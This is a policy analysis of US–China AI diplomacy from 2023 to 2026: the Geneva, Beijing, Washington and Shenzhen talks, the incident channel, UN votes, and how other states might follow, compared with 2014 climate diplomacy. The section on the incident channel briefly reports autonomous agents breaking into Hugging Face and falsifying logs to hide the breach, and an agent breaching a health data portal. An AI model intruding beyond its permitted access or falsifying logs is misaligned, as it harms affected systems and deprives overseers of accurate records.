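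The Chinese side had more expertise than that account suggests. According to Geopolitechs, the science ministry, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, Xie's old agency, all took part. But they supported the foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America, and the officials who usually negotiate technical AI rules did not lead. The White House National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side as a specialised channel on safety and misuse. Better-matched experts would have helped, but the two governments also wanted different things from the meeting.

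In separate accounts, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese had complained about American restrictions such as export controls on chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, an idea the United States did not endorse. The two governments announced no joint statement, project or rules. They later agreed to a second round, but it did not take place while Biden was president.

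When Biden and Xi last met, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

MacCarthy and Schonander note that the affirmation was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. The 2014 climate pledges worked similarly, but Obama and Xi had each set a target that outsiders could later measure, whereas nobody outside a nuclear command can see how far its officers rely on software. The affirmation also required little of Washington, which had made the same commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear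 policy, so the gain was that Xi now stated it too.

Biden left office two months later. Many people expected Donald Trump's administration to revive the talks, but Geopolitechs describes the administration as lukewarm and more interested in bargaining over chips and computing power. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they set up two tracks for regular contact between senior officials, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead the economic track, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, the political one. The AI talks later went to the economic track, although diplomats and security officials had led them in Geneva.

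### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to an announcement by the American AI company Anthropic on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The episode gave officials in both capitals a concrete case to discuss.

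Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had not yet formally announced one. In its fact sheet on the visit, it reported agreement on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and on supporting each other as hosts of that year's G20 and APEC summits.

Trump was doubtful. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI, he replied, "That could be". He said he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists, though he gave no date. Beijing had confirmed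 that talks would take place but had said little about their subject. Guo had spoken broadly of developing and governing AI for the good of the international community.

Over the summer, American specialists argued about what the talks should be for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wanted a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biological weapons and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals were too ambitious. They wanted government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, and they wanted to leave red lines until the two sides trusted each other more.

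MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under a parallel approach, each government adopts safeguards for its own reasons, not because the other has done so or has given something in return, and tells the other what it is doing. The 2014 climate pledges were parallel in this sense, but Obama and Xi also published them, which gave other governments something to respond to. Experts could compare testing methods for years without producing a public commitment like that. The two writers would accept this, because they do not want the talks to aim at shared norms.

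### Washington, September 2026

The two governments next discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. The discussion took place during the eighth round of that period's trade talks, held by He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The round also covered tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards and an extension of the tariff truce. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports the AI dialogues in a single sentence at the end, after several lines on trade. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

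Putting AI in the trade talks had advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent met often and had their presidents' attention, and the coming summits gave them deadlines, which Stern had found useful in the climate talks. But a quarrel over tariffs could now delay the AI discussions, and neither man was an AI specialist. In July, after rumours that Beijing would send Cai Qi, a senior Communist Party leader, MacCarthy and Schonander had warned that the mismatch at Geneva might recur and urged Washington to pair its senior officials with technical experts.

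At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange in the Dialogue was due to take place by November.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry published almost the same two commitments, but called them a China–US AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump preferred the term "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". The dispute is trivial, but it was possible only because each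 government issued its own text, whereas in 2014 both presidents had endorsed the same one.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

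#### What the incident channel leaves open

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stephen Wu, an investor AFP consulted, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

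Recent events show why a channel might be useful. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He could not see how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

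In September the two governments agreed only to set up a phone line for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital network, the company would still have to notice and tell its own government. Officials in Washington would have to decide that the event was serious enough to report, then reach someone in Beijing with the authority to act. That person would have to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

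The earlier steps depend on domestic rules. Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need technical staff. In May Bessent had said that everything the American companies were doing with the government on safety was voluntary. Trump has since signed an executive order that sets out how the companies should work with officials on the risks of their models.

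Experts also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese company's servers and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly go to the leaders.

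To persuade the other side that an intrusion was accidental, a government might have to reveal how the model worked or what the company's logs contained, which would be valuable information to a rival. Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and specific issues would wait for November. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report. Neither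 country's September commitment contains any of this. The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could move ahead of the federal government and build trust with China first.

In a panel discussion reported by VOA, McGuire said the September results might already be near the most the relationship would allow. He said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which gave it less reason to accept limits. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

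### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the dialogue a fuller agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before companies release them and how they keep people in charge of the technology. AFP reported the same remark. He also described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly. In May he had spoken only of keeping models from non-state actors, so the American aims had moved closer to the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended.

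Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter, with Xi welcoming Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, over Beijing's objections. Judging by the presidents' public remarks, the AI understanding survived the chip dispute.

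#### Two accounts of one meeting

Accounts differ on what the presidents agreed about AI. Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

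The Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, does not mention military decisions. According to it, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not say that Trump agreed or that the two leaders had reached an understanding.

The accounts are compatible, since an army that keeps its AI under human control would presumably involve people in its major decisions. But they would commit China to different things. Xi's sentence covers all civilian and military uses of AI, and is so general that almost any government could endorse it. Bessent's covers only military uses but could, if someone defined the terms, rule out particular weapons or procedures. China has confirmed only the general version. According to the Czech news report *O životě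 a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz), the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems.

Bessent's own phrases also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of each target, while a rule about launching major operations would apply only at the start. A commander who approved an attack in the morning and let software choose the targets for the rest of the day would keep the second rule but break the first. The Czech report raises the same question of whether a human would have to approve the whole operation or every strike.

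VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House, and he had told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report. This was warmer than in May, when he had thought guardrails hard to combine with competition. But at the APEC summit he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and on his return he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Since he did not say what the guardrails were, other governments can learn little from his change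 of tone about what the United States will do.

#### Whether Shenzhen went further than Lima

If Bessent's account is accurate, Xi accepted more in Shenzhen than he had in Lima two years earlier. The Lima affirmation covered only nuclear weapons, while the new one would also cover major conventional operations. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the decision to use one is easy to identify and already subject to special military procedures. "Major military actions" is a much looser category, and AI could give commanders an advantage in speed there every day.

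But the White House put Biden and Xi's Lima affirmation into formal language, while the only public record of the Shenzhen one is a television interview. A future Chinese government could deny having agreed to anything beyond human control in general, and nobody could produce a document to contradict it. The climate announcement was not binding either, but both countries had to explain themselves when they were judged against its text.

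Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless their governments defined which decisions must stay with people. A human would then still be involved, as Bessent requires, but might do little more than approve what the AI recommended.

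The United States is moving in the same direction. On 30 September, four days after Xi flew home from Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command could still comply with the understanding by keeping people in charge of its systems. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in the armed forces, but according to Frudd neither has passed, so no new law requires commanders to follow the understanding as Bessent described it.

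### Before the G20 summit in Miami

The next session of the SI Dialogue was due on 27 November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported beforehand, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing the agenda and participant list within the trade consultation mechanism. It is unclear whether the session went ahead.

Trump and Xi were then due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). Trade was likely to dominate, since the tariff truce would expire on 10 January 2027 and the planned tariff cuts still needed final approval. The G20 could in principle take up an understanding on AI, as it took up the tripling of renewable energy in 2023. But officials quoted in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) said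 the American hosts had cut back the agenda and saw the summit largely as a backdrop for the two presidents' meeting.

The two governments have been far more specific about trade than about AI. Their Board of Trade has a first package of $30 billion of goods in each direction, and it held its inaugural meeting by video on 13 November. They have so far set no such figures or dates for AI, either because they chose not to or because they could not agree on any.

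It may be fairer to compare the 2026 results with the climate diplomacy of 2013, the year before the two countries announced any targets. Trump and Xi also met more often in 2026 than Obama and Xi did in 2013 or 2014, which should help officials finish what they start. But in 2013 every government had already agreed to conclude a climate treaty by 2015, so the two countries' officials could work backwards from that date. The AI talks have no such deadline. When asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for the world, Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, which is the kind of arrangement Trump rejects.

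The table sets the two AI understandings of autumn 2026 beside the climate announcement.

| | Joint announcement, November 2014 | SI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | US emissions 26–28% below 2005; a peak in China's carbon dioxide; about 20% non-fossil energy in China | None | Human involvement in "major military actions", by Bessent's account; AI under human control, by China's |
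| Dates | 2025 for the United States, around 2030 for China | Next exchange by November 2026; no date for opening the channel | None |
| Published text | One joint text | Two separate texts with nearly the same commitments but different names for the technology | Chinese readout without the military point; no written American text of it |
| Domestic measures | US power-plant rules already proposed; Chinese targets to go into five-year plans | None announced with it; Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that make companies report incidents | None announced with it; two US bills on human control not passed |
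| Named multilateral destination | The 2015 Paris conference, under the UNFCCC | None in common; China favours the UN | None |

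## 2023–2026: whether other states would follow an AI understanding

Trump and Xi have not agreed on a forum where other governments could take up what the two leaders settled in 2026. Since 2023, though, those governments have had several chances to respond to AI texts, including some that the United States and China both backed and others that one or both rejected.

### Texts that both powers backed

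In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm, deliberate or accidental, and that governments should keep meeting about it. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold their own talks on AI, so the multilateral text came before the bilateral one. In the climate talks, the bilateral announcement of 2014 came first.

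The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March with 123 co-sponsors including China, supported AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, urged rich countries to close the gap in AI with poorer ones. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. It called for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment, which could be read as a criticism of American chip controls. Washington probably tolerated the phrase because the resolution was not binding.

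Other states readily joined texts that both powers supported, but no government had to pass a law, publish a number or report to anyone. By contrast, the governments that followed the 2014 climate announcement each filed a target that others could check. The 2024 resolutions also left out military uses, on which the two powers were most likely to disagree.

Governments took up that subject at a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the roughly 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and neither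 the United States nor China did.

The fall in endorsements from about 60 to about 35 suggests that some governments are reluctant to accept military rules that neither power accepts. When China withheld its endorsement in Seoul but the United States did not, the total barely changed. But three summits are limited evidence, and some delegates in Spain blamed the fall on uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe.

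### Texts that Washington opposed

In February 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. The student essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) notes that 61 countries and blocs signed it anyway. China was one of them. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not cover national security enough, so Britain was not simply following Washington.

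The votes at the UN since then have mostly gone the same way.

| Subject | Body and date | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear command systems | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Did not oppose |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
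| Approval of the UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, February 2026 | Only two against | Against | Did not oppose |
| Russian text on the panel and the Global Dialogue | Second Committee, November 2026 | 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstaining | Opposed | For |

#### Nuclear command

The first vote is surprising because Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons only a year earlier. The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea among the states that joined the United States in voting against the resolution.

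Mennesson and Harjani, of the Singaporean research school RSIS, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The American, British and French delegates complained that it did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to these systems, and China gave a similar reason. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan, which abstained, said the resolution ignored differences in how nuclear states manage such systems and how much they disclose.

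The resolution also covered more than Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation, which concerned the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It applied to command and control, which includes the systems that watch for an attack, prepare plans and carry orders. If a country let AI sort its radar warnings with little supervision but left the launch decision to its president, it would respect the affirmation but arguably breach the resolution. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish their policies, a request that was not in the affirmation.

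The narrower sentence may therefore have better prospects than the vote suggests. India abstained in 2025, but in October 2026 its delegate told the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have thus publicly supported roughly what Biden and Xi said. Washington and Beijing could invite the other four to repeat it, though those states would only be promising what they probably do already. Russia's agreement would matter most, but its delegates have been the most hostile to binding rules.

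#### Military AI

American opposition also changed few votes on military AI. The committee approved the first resolution on the subject in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States voted for that resolution, then against its successor a year later (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Its delegates argued that the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, over "the United States of America's warfighters".

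Burundi and Israel, which had not opposed the 2024 text, voted against the new one with the United States, but the number of votes in favour rose slightly, to 167. The number in favour of resolutions on autonomous weapons did not change. The committee approved one with 164 votes in 2023, when China abstained and the United States did not object, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Assembly approved the 2025 text with 164 votes, and the United States voted against it.

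Most governments vote on AI without waiting for the United States and China, unlike in the climate talks, where smaller emitters could reasonably hold back until the largest had moved. A US–China deal is therefore less necessary for winning majorities on AI, but those majorities have achieved little because the countries with the strongest military AI can ignore them.

The first UN meeting on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026 under the General Assembly's resolution. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus, and the United States did not attend. American forces had used an AI system, Maven, to help find targets in Iran between February and April. In October, American delegates argued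 that the UN was not the right place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

#### The scientific panel

In February 2026 the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called a "foundational step". Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

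In November a much larger group opposed a Russian draft about the same panel. The draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, called for developing countries to have wider access to AI and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to the Russian news site 72news. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies, and that the EU objected that it tried to influence another UN process before talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Most of these countries had not opposed the panel itself in February.

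The difference probably has more to do with the sponsors and the procedure than with the panel. Any AI text from one camp now risks a vote along these lines, even if its content is mild. A text that the United States and China proposed together would avoid much of that risk, which is perhaps the best argument that a bilateral deal would help at the UN. The Assembly was due to take the final vote on the Russian draft in December.

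### Where a US–China text could go

In 2014 the two presidents could direct their announcement to treaty talks that every government had already joined. An AI text could be taken to several forums, but the United States and China disagree about most of them.

The UN has a new scientific panel, meant to assess evidence on AI, and a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Neither can make rules. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to recognise a dangerous loss of control of an AI system, the panel could examine their method, and other governments could discuss it at the Dialogue without committing to adopt it.

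Washington nevertheless regards such bodies as a first step toward binding international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The panel has no such powers, but the worry has some basis. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess the science, and within ten years they had agreed on a climate convention and then the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits. The Trump administration wants to avoid a treaty of that kind.

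China took the opposite side at that meeting, and the two countries clashed again at the Council in September 2026. The Russian technology site CNews reports that the American delegate refused to hand responsibility to international organisations. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and said that opposing them helped certain major powers keep their lead through monopoly. Li's China Focus essay says that by 2025 the two countries had reversed the roles they played two years earlier. The United States, which led the first UN resolution on AI, did change its position, but China has been fairly consistent, since it also wanted the UN at the centre in 2024.

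Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025 and Xi promoted at the APEC summit that autumn. A Chinese-led organisation could offer developing countries training and technology, but the Trump administration has told its agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and is unlikely to join. If the results of the SI Dialogue were handed to the new organisation, they would look like a Chinese project, and American allies would have a reason to stay away.

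Fewer of these objections apply to some smaller venues. The next summit on military AI is due in Nairobi in April 2027. American and Chinese engineers already sit on the AI standards committee run by ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, includes government testing bodies from countries such as the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

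Alternatively, Washington and Beijing could do without a forum, publish a short commitment and invite other governments to issue the same words in their own names, perhaps through letters that the UN circulates. Governments added their pledges to the Copenhagen Accord in much the same way. This approach would be easier to reconcile with the American position because no institution would gain authority over anyone, but nobody would be responsible for following up.

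### How an understanding could spread

#### Opening the incident channel

The incident channel connects Washington and Beijing, but the breach that Australia reported suggests that the victim of an AI incident can be a third country. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a health data portal in Brazil, the channel would not help Brazilian officials unless someone passed on the warning.

The US and Chinese governments could each promise to warn any state affected by an incident that began with a company under its jurisdiction, using the same form and threshold as in the bilateral channel, without adding every country to that channel. Governments took a similar step after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and by September had adopted a convention that requires a state that has a nuclear accident to notify other states it might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic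 Energy Agency.

Other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders, and Swedish monitors picked up the Chernobyl release before Moscow admitted it. A government that discovered an AI intrusion before the victim did could stay silent with much less risk. It might also worry that details shared with 100 governments would reach hackers. A workable agreement might give third countries only what they need to protect themselves, such as the affected software and the time of the intrusion, while Washington and Beijing kept the technical logs to themselves.

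This would be immediately useful to other states and would require little of them. But Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which they have not done.

#### Shared testing methods

Governments and companies test advanced models before release, for example by checking how much help a model gives with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods, a third country could compare models from both countries.

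A second student essay, Charlie Andrade's *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), recommends the ISO and IEC committee for this work. He compares it to aviation, where, by his account, technicians agreed on how to measure safety before governments agreed on what to do about the results. He argues that companies avoided American tariffs by shipping through Vietnam or Mexico, but that they could not avoid a specification by rerouting their goods.

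Firms can usually ignore ISO standards, which are voluntary until a law or a customer requires them. The standards would spread fastest if buyers insisted on them. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a model without a test report in the common format, even if it had no experts able to run the tests. Both American and Chinese suppliers would then have to provide the report if they wanted the contract.

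The testing method has to be reliable enough to deserve other countries' trust. A model can do much better at a dangerous task when a skilled tester prompts it, so two laboratories that follow the same written procedure may still get different results. Some test questions, especially those about weapons, are also dangerous to publish. The two governments would probably have to share the general procedure widely but keep some of the test content secret, and other countries would have to accept that content without checking it.

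Much of the preparation could go ahead without new diplomacy. Li recommends regular contact between the unofficial expert dialogues and the two countries' standards bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and China's TC260 committee. Andrade cites a finding that in the first six months of 2025 China published as many national standards on AI safety as it had over the three years before. If the two countries wait too long, each may have a finished set of its own standards to defend.

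#### Common definitions

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019. In August 2024 they published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Li considers some of its definitions more precise than those either government uses, but there is no procedure for adopting them in official documents.

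Definitions could spread the way the six words on "national circumstances" did in 2014, when delegates at Lima copied them from the joint announcement. But those words worked because each side could interpret them as it liked. A definition of a reportable incident would be useless if it were that flexible, since two governments could look at the same event and disagree about whether to call. More exact wording will be harder for the two powers to agree on and will give other countries more reason to ask for changes.

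The two powers would also have to settle their dispute over the name "super intelligence", which other governments have little reason to adopt.

#### Rules for exporting models and chips

If Washington and Beijing both required exporters to test advanced models, or to check who was buying large numbers of AI chips, buyers everywhere would face those rules as terms of sale, which a conference could not impose. Neither country would then lose customers to the other by having stricter rules. The two are now competing for these customers. American policy treats the country's AI systems as a strategic export, and Andrade notes that Chinese companies sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

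Nuclear export controls offer a precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to agree on common conditions for selling nuclear technology. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. The original members could agree during the Cold War partly because neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb.

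Many states would see an AI version as a cartel. China's 2024 resolution called for equal opportunities, and the November 2026 draft warned against monopoly. China voted for that warning, so it could hardly divide the market with the United States without losing support in the G77. Rules that set conditions on sales to everyone would be easier to defend than rules that decided which countries could buy. A rule about chips would be even harder to defend, because American chip controls are aimed at China itself.

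Countries would accept such rules because they had no other supplier. The rules would apply widely, but the arrangement would not resemble the Paris Agreement, under which governments chose their own targets.

### Emissions and compute

The importance of other states' consent depends partly on how much of the problem lies in their territory. The United States and China produced 38% of world greenhouse gas emissions by the UN's Paris figures, and about 45% by Legal Planet's. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the two countries had about 90% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

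The United States and China produced 38% of world emissions in 2014, so if both had halved their emissions and no other country had acted, the world total would have fallen by 19%. If both now applied a safety rule to all the large AI systems on their territory, it would cover about 90% of the world's computing power for such systems.

Neither the United States nor China alone could have kept the Paris Agreement from taking effect. If an AI treaty used the same 55% threshold but applied it to compute instead of emissions, the United States could meet it alone, and all other countries together would have only 25% of compute. The treaty would then depend much more on US willingness to start than on whether other states were willing to follow.

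Andrade estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries own the most advanced chips and models, few enough for a government to summon their chief executives. He thinks a rule agreed now would bind these organisations, but one agreed in five years might not.

The estimates are uncertain because Epoch's database contains a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and owners have reasons to hide some of them, particularly in China. The database also records where the machines are, not who uses them. More importantly, even a small share outside the United States and China could be enough to train a leading model, which does not take a tenth of the world's compute. If a single site in a third country could support such a training run, a company that disliked the rules at home could move the work there.

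#### Chip suppliers

Other countries also control much of the AI chip supply chain. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. If the United States and China wanted to track large quantities of chips, they would need sales records from these companies. No third country had comparable influence over how the two powers cut their emissions.

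These governments have interests that Washington and Beijing do not share. Taiwan in particular would be wary of any US–China arrangement covering its main industry, since Beijing claims the island as its territory. The Dutch and South Korean governments have already restricted some exports under American pressure, at a cost to their companies, and would probably want to be consulted this time.

#### Data-centre hosts

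Countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have attracted large data centres, many full of American chips. Their governments decide who may enter the buildings, what the operators must report and whether to cut off the power in an emergency. An agreement that covered American and Chinese companies only at home would leave gaps wherever they rented machines abroad.

Host countries could find reasons to cooperate, since they want a steady supply of chips and an accident might damage their own networks first. But each would also be tempted to offer lighter rules than its neighbours to win the next project. The United States and China would have to apply their rules to companies or chips wherever they are, or bring the main hosts in early.

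#### Users of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A rule on training in the United States or China can require tests before publication. After that, any protection depends on the country where people use the model, through its police, banks and hospitals, and the companies that rent out servers.

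Smaller countries will also be able to train more capable models themselves. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that only the largest clusters can train today would take a tenth of the compute in a little over two years. A US–China agreement could delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and the delay might be valuable, but other countries would have to use the time to prepare.

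The interests of the two powers and other states may conflict over free models, which are the most affordable way for many poorer countries to get advanced AI. If Washington and Beijing decided together that some models were too dangerous to publish, the states that voted against monopoly in November 2026 could say that the two leaders had denied others what they kept for themselves. Developing countries objected in much the same way to limits on their emissions before rich states had cut theirs, and at Paris they obtained money and flexible reporting rules along with the treaty.

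Washington and Beijing would probably have to offer something comparable, such as computing time, help with testing, or early access to protective tools. Li suggests that the two countries jointly train officials and experts from Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, hosted by a country both accept, such as Singapore. The sums need not be large at first. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November because no one had secured the money for the poorest countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

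## Why security rivalry makes AI harder to bargain over than emissions

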